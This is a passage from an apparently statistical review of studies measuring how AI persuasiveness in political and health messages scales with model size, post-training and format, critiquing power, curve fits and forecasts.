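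Hölbling and colleagues then looked for the causes of this variation. On its own, the choice of model made no significant difference. When they added the format and the topic to the analysis, Claude models were significantly less persuasive than GPT-4 (−0.24, p = 0.007), and the older GPT-3 family was significantly more persuasive (+0.22, p = 0.033). The combined analysis explained 82% of the variation between studies.

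That percentage is much less impressive than it looks. Each of the seven studies had a unique combination of model family, format and topic, and the analysis used six coefficients to describe them. With almost as many coefficients as studies, a close fit is nearly guaranteed. Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn about this risk of overfitting.

The studies also can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format. All three estimates for Claude come from conversations, and all five for the GPT-3 family come from single messages. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. The surprising advantage of GPT-3 over GPT-4 is therefore more likely to come from differences in format and topic than from the models.

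Each estimate also compares a model with a particular group of humans. The evidence on Claude and GPT-4 in political conversations comes from two comparisons by one team, with 3,900 and 4,511 people, and two by Salvi and colleagues, with 300 each. If the human persuasion was more effective in the Claude experiments than in the GPT-4 experiments, Claude would look worse even if the two models were equally persuasive. More studies of this kind would give a more precise estimate of the average difference between models and humans, but they would not settle whether Claude or GPT-4 is more persuasive.

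## Claims that larger models are more persuasive

A ranking of four chatbots applies only to those four, whereas the claim that larger models are more persuasive is about models in general, including ones that nobody has built yet. The tested models are only a sample of these, and as with messages and issues, more participants cannot make up for too few models.

Suppose researchers plot the persuasive effects of *J* models against the logarithm of their size and fit a straight line. The steepness of that line is the scaling slope, and its standard error is roughly

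√((ν² + σ²/*n*)/*J*)/*s*

Here ν is the standard deviation of the models' true effects around the line, *n* is the number of people per model, and *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the model sizes. The table uses an *s* of one factor of ten, a σ of 16 pp and a ν of 1.3 pp, close to the figure for the commercial models discussed below.

| Models | People per model | Total people | Standard error of the slope |
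|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.44 pp |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.41 pp |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.33 pp |

Recruiting ten times as many people lowers the standard error by 6%, whereas spreading the original 10,000 people over twice as many models lowers it by 25%.

The formula also assumes that nothing else, such as post-training, changes systematically with model size. If something does, adding participants cannot separate its effect from the effect of size.

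### Anthropic's rising generations

Anthropic made an early claim about scaling in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (April 2024), which compared five of the company's models. Two were small and cheap (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku), and three were the most capable of their generation (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus). In both groups, each new generation scored higher than the last, which the company called "a clear scaling trend".

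The study had 3,832 participants and covered 56 claims on topics with little public debate, such as rules for space exploration. Each model wrote an argument of about 250 words for every claim under each of four prompts. Three people read each argument and rated their support for the claim on a seven-point scale before and after, which gives 672 pairs of ratings per model (56 × 4 × 3).

Most people changed their rating by one point or not at all. If the standard deviation of these changes was about one point, the study could reliably detect differences of 0.15 points between two models, or 2.5% of the length of the scale. If each generation added 0.1 points, the study would have had a 45% chance of detecting any given step, but a 96% chance of detecting the full rise from Claude 1.3 to Claude 3 Opus. Showing that each generation is more persuasive than the last is therefore much harder than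 showing that the newest model is more persuasive than the oldest.

The chart is inconclusive because its error bars extend only one standard error either side of each score. If two such bars just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16. The order of the scores is also weak evidence, since five equally persuasive models would produce the same pattern one time in 12. Anthropic tested every pair, correcting for the false discovery rate, but the main text gives only one result, that Claude 3 Opus did not differ significantly from human writers. The other results, on which the claim about each step depends, are in an appendix.

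Even if the increase from each generation to the next was significant, it wouldn't show that larger models are more persuasive, because generations can differ in training data and post-training as well as size, and the study doesn't report the models' sizes. The comparison of Claude 3 Haiku with the larger Claude 3 Opus is closer to a test of size because they belong to the same generation, but it is only one pair. Five models from one developer also can't show how fast persuasiveness rises with size, although Axios reported in *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024) that the company's models had "steadily and rapidly improved".

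### A straight line on a logarithmic axis

The 24-model experiment with single messages was a much better test because it covered several model families and 22 of the models had the same post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a slope of 1.26 pp (0.65 to 1.87) per unit of the natural logarithm of the number of parameters. That is about 2.9 pp (1.5 to 4.3) for a tenfold increase in size, or 0.9 pp for a doubling.

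A straight line on a logarithmic axis means diminishing returns, because each step along the axis multiplies the model's size. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters adds 2.9 pp, and so does going from 10 to 100 billion. The second step takes ten times as many extra parameters, so each one adds a tenth as much on average. But the line never levels off, so persuasiveness would keep rising at a steady pace if developers made their models ten times larger every few years.

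The title of the June 2024 preprint called this pattern a "log scaling law". The version published in March 2025 has the same slope and interval, but its title refers to "diminishing returns" instead. Between the two versions, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the logarithmic curve with four alternatives, an analysis they had not registered. The table shows how much worse each curve scores than the best one on AIC and BIC, two standard measures that combine closeness of fit with a penalty for complexity. The last column is the average error when predicting a model left out of the fit.

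| Curve | AIC, compared with best | BIC, compared with best | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic (S-shaped, levels off) | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic (S-shaped, levels off) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Logarithmic | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

The data rule out only the last curve with any confidence. The two S-shaped curves score best on AIC, but the logarithmic curve is nearly as good as the best on BIC. The old title named one of the five curves. The new title is safer because all five describe diminishing returns.

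The choice between the curves depends heavily on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the only models above 72 billion parameters. Their sizes are guesses, and they are the only two with their developers' own post-training. If they score lower than a straight line predicts, the cause could be their size, their post-training or a wrong guess about their size. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the comparison with a size of 1.7 trillion parameters instead of 300 billion, and the S-shaped curves gained further support. This tests whether the result depends on the guessed size, but post-training could still explain any lower scores.

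### How a small model can match a large one

The slope implies that a model with 300 billion parameters should be about 4.7 pp more persuasive than one with 7 billion (1.26 × ln(300/7)). Yet Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. Both results can be correct, because the slope describes the average difference between models of those sizes, and a particular pair can differ from that average.

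Individual models lie above or below the line. Their true effects vary by about 1 pp around it, and a score based on 30 messages and a few hundred readers adds further error. Claude's lead over Qwen1.5-7B had to reach about 2.5 pp to be significant. If the true average gap is 4.7 pp, a contrast like this one would still miss that threshold about 14% of the time. The experiment included five models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, so the chance that at least one of them would appear to tie with Claude was about 40%. (These are rough calculations from the published variance components.)

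If the curve flattens near the top, the true gap is smaller than 4.7 pp, which would also help explain the tie. But the tie is poor evidence that the curve flattens, since readers hear about Qwen1.5-7B because it did well for its size.

The claim that the largest models are "only slightly more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size holds only if the gains from size flatten in this way. Under the straight-line fit, a tenfold increase in size adds 2.9 percentage points, about half the average persuasive effect of 5.77 points.

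### Whether coherent writing explains the trend

Hackenburg and colleagues also argued that persuasiveness may soon stop rising with model size, given why it rises in the first place. They gave each message up to three points for task completion: one for legible English, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the assigned side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 97% of judgments. GPT-4, which agreed with the human scores 96% of the time, then scored all the messages.

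Models that averaged two points or fewer for task completion did not persuade anyone, while those that scored between 2.5 and 3 had much larger effects. Adjusting for task completion shrank the scaling slope towards zero, and it was no longer significant. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already had perfect scores, so if larger models are more persuasive only because they complete the task, even larger models should not be more persuasive than these two.

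The preprint said that size appears to help "only to the extent that" it improves task completion. The published article calls task completion a potential mediator and says that the inference "should be held lightly". The weaker wording is right because the analysis was unregistered and nobody randomly assigned coherence to models. Larger models probably improve in many ways, including how well they choose arguments. Because the task completion score also rises with size, the analysis will attribute some of the effect of those other improvements to it. The score also cannot distinguish a competent message from an excellent one, because both get three points.

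Conversation studies partly test whether larger models are more persuasive only because they write coherently and stay on topic. Two Llama models with the same post-training, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion, should both be able to do that, but the larger one was 3.5 pp more persuasive in the first conversation study and 1.7 pp more persuasive in the second. Staying coherent over seven turns may be harder than writing 200 words, but gaps of that size suggest that larger models have some other advantage, which may be that they provide more information. In the conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. A 200-word message has little room for extra facts, so a ceiling on the persuasiveness of short messages may not apply to conversations.

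Task completion therefore probably explains why the smallest models fail. It has not been shown to explain the whole trend, and the ceiling on persuasiveness that would follow if it did is also unproven.

### Scaling slopes in conversations

In the 19-model experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training. Compute depends on the number of parameters and on the amount of training text. They estimated slopes for the 17 models without special training for persuasion, some of which appeared in more than one study:

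| Models | Estimates | Slope per tenfold compute | 95% interval | Smallest detectable slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 22 | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 | 0.8 pp |
| 10 uniformly trained | 12 | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 | 0.6 pp |
| 7 developer-trained | 10 | 0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 | 2.1 pp |

The last column, calculated from the published standard errors, is the smallest true slope that each analysis would detect with 80% power.

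These slopes are not directly comparable with the 2.9 pp for single messages, which is per tenfold increase in parameters, not compute. If developers train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times as much text, compute rises a hundredfold, and 2.9 pp per tenfold parameters becomes about 1.5 pp per tenfold compute. If they keep the amount of text the same, the slope remains 2.9 pp. So there is little basis yet for Hackenburg and colleagues' suggestion that conversations may benefit more from scale than single messages do.

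The choice of measure also matters when comparing individual models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen1.5-32B were trained with almost the same compute, because Llama has a quarter of the parameters but nearly four times the training text. Qwen was 2.1 percentage points more persuasive (p = 0.004, calculated roughly and not corrected for multiple comparisons). The number of parameters may matter more than compute, or the Qwen family may be better at this task.

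The slope for uniformly trained models is the most convincing of the three because it is the most precise and doesn't depend on differences between the Qwen and Llama families. Separate lines fitted to the first study's seven Qwen models and three Llama models have slopes of about 2.7 and 2.1 pp (calculated from the published effects).

The slope for developer-trained models is far less precise. Three OpenAI models that appear at least twice in the commercial comparisons, or differ only in post-training, account for much of the data, and the sizes of most commercial models are estimates by people outside the companies. Even if the true slope were 1.83 pp, as for the uniformly trained models, this analysis would find a significant slope only about two thirds of the time. Lines fitted separately to the three studies have slopes of 0.1, 1.4 and −0.7 pp, so the result depends on which few models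 each study included.

The ten estimates lie about 1.4 pp from the fitted line on average, and chance variation among participants accounts for only a small part of that. Even an unlimited number of participants per model would therefore have reduced the standard error of the slope only from 0.76 to about 0.7 pp. Detecting a slope of 1 pp with 80% power would take about 45 estimates with a similar range of model sizes.

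These results do not show that size doesn't matter for commercial models, because the interval includes 1.59 and, barely, 1.83 as well as zero. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the difference between the two groups directly and found that the slope was 1.39 pp lower for developer-trained models (−2.72 to −0.11). That difference is significant but fragile, because subtracting the two separately estimated slopes gives 1.51 pp with a standard error of 0.79, for a p-value of about 0.06.

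### Models of equal size

The clearest sign that post-training confounds comparisons by model size comes from models of the same size. The two versions of GPT-4o differ in persuasiveness by 3.50 percentage points, although outside estimates put their training compute at the same level. Qwen1.5-72B, whose size is published, was 2.4 percentage points more persuasive with its developer's post-training than with the researchers' uniform training (p ≈ 0.001).

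The uniformly trained models show what one would expect from size alone. The next table extends their line to the developer-trained models, ignoring differences between studies:

| Model | Expected from compute | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | 6.1 pp | 8.7 pp |
| Qwen1.5-110B-chat | 6.5 pp | 7.7 pp |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7 pp | 8.5 pp |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.8 pp | 8.4 to 8.6 pp |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 8.8 pp | 11.8 pp |
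| GPT-4.5 | 10.2 pp | 10.5 to 11.4 pp |
| Grok-3 | 10.8 pp | 9.1 pp |

The three smallest models do better than expected and Grok-3, the largest, does worse, which flattens the slope. Post-training could produce this pattern if it raised the smaller models' persuasive effects by 1 to 3 pp and did less for Grok-3. A limit on how far anyone can be persuaded could also flatten the slope, but a hard limit near 10 pp is implausible because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 reached more than 15 pp with the information prompt.

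Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that post-training matters more than size for the persuasiveness of near-future models. The evidence that it *can* matter more than a tenfold increase in compute is strong, since the 3.50 pp gap between two versions of GPT-4o is well above the 1.59 pp gain from such an increase. They also write that the GPT-4o gap exceeds the gain from a hundredfold increase, estimated at 3.19 pp. That difference is only 0.3 pp, with a standard error of about 0.6, so the two could easily be equal. The comparison is also between one unusually large gap and an average slope, so another update to the same model might change its persuasiveness much less.

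### Ten or a hundred times more compute

To predict how persuasive future models will be, researchers have to extend the line beyond the data. The result depends on which models they use:

| Slope taken from | 10 times more compute | 100 times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 models | +1.6 pp (1.1 to 2.1) | +3.2 pp (2.1 to 4.3) |
| Uniformly trained models | +1.8 pp (1.4 to 2.3) | +3.7 pp (2.8 to 4.5) |
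| Developer-trained models | +0.3 pp (−1.2 to 1.9) | +0.6 pp (−2.4 to 3.7) |

The first row matches the published forecast, which starts from 10.6 percentage points for the leading models of May 2025. The other rows and all the intervals come from multiplying the published slopes. The third row is the most relevant because future commercial models will have their developers' post-training, but it is also the least informative.

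The intervals are too narrow because they assume that the line stays straight. Hackenburg and colleagues kept the straight line because a flexible curve did not predict left-out estimates significantly better. But among the uniformly trained models, the curve did predict better, by nearly two standard errors, and 12 estimates are too few to establish that the relationship is linear. By a rough calculation, the gain in the first study was about 2.4 pp per tenfold increase in compute up to roughly 10²⁴ operations and 1.5 pp beyond that. Only Llama models lie in the upper range, so a difference between model families could explain the smaller gain.

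The choice of curve matters even more for single messages. Under the best-fitting S-shaped curve, a model with 30 trillion parameters would be 1.25 pp more persuasive than one with 300 billion. The gain would be up to 5 pp under a power law and 5.8 pp under the registered slope. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the difference between 1 and 5 pp could decide an election. No curve fits the data so much better that a forecaster could safely ignore the others.

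Forecasts for a specific model are even less certain. If commercial models vary around the line as much as they did in these experiments, a model would be more persuasive than one with a tenth of its compute about 80% of the time with a slope of 1.59 pp, and 57% of the time with a slope of 0.32 pp.

### Evidence from 2026

Chen and colleagues conclude from two experiments that recent gains in general capability "drive a substantial increase" in political persuasiveness. They tested seven recent models but did not estimate a scaling slope. Their main evidence is that all seven outperformed campaign advertisements, whereas an earlier study by the same team found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and human persuasion. This evidence compares one older model with seven newer ones across separate experiments.

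Their own data allow a slightly better test, because Grok 4 took part both in August and in November 2025. On the minimum wage, it moved 12.7% of people the first time and 10.7% the second, so raw scores from the two experiments are not comparable. But Grok 4 can serve as a common reference:

| Developer | Lead over Grok 4, August | Lead over Grok 4, November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 3.2 points | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 6.0 points |
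| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: −1.0 | GPT-5: 3.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 1.4 | Gemini 3: 2.9 |

All three developers' newer models did better relative to Grok 4, by 3.0 points on average. The published effects imply a standard error of roughly 1.6 points and a p-value of about 0.07. The design also changed between August, when the chatbots argued only against raising the minimum wage, and November, when they argued against whatever view the person held. The newer models are probably more persuasive, but this does not show that size or general capability is the reason. Grok 4 finished last in November, although its developer had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult exam of expert knowledge.

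The 2026 comparison with human persuaders found an average effect of nearly 14 pp, about 3 pp above the 10.6 pp for the leading models of 2025. If the straight line held, a rise of that size would require roughly 100 times more compute in about a year. Better post-training and differences between the studies are both likelier explanations.

### Which claims survive

The direction of the effect of model size is well established for models with the same post-training. Larger models were more persuasive in single messages and in conversations, in two countries, and across several model families.

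Across the model sizes that researchers have tested, ten times more compute adds roughly 1 to 2.5 percentage points to a model's persuasive effect in conversations if post-training stays the same. Each added parameter contributes less than the one before, but there is no good evidence either that persuasiveness reaches a ceiling or that it keeps rising logarithmically without limit.

Among the commercial models that most people use, size predicts persuasiveness poorly. It is unclear whether size has a smaller effect on these models than on uniformly trained ones, or has the same effect but differences in post-training hide it.

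A developer could answer that question by applying its own post-training to models of several sizes. If those models varied around the line as little as the uniformly trained models did, the developer could detect a slope of about 1.2 pp by testing seven sizes, spread evenly over a thousandfold range of compute, with about 1,000 people each. The total of about 7,000 people is less than a tenth of the number in the 19-model experiments.
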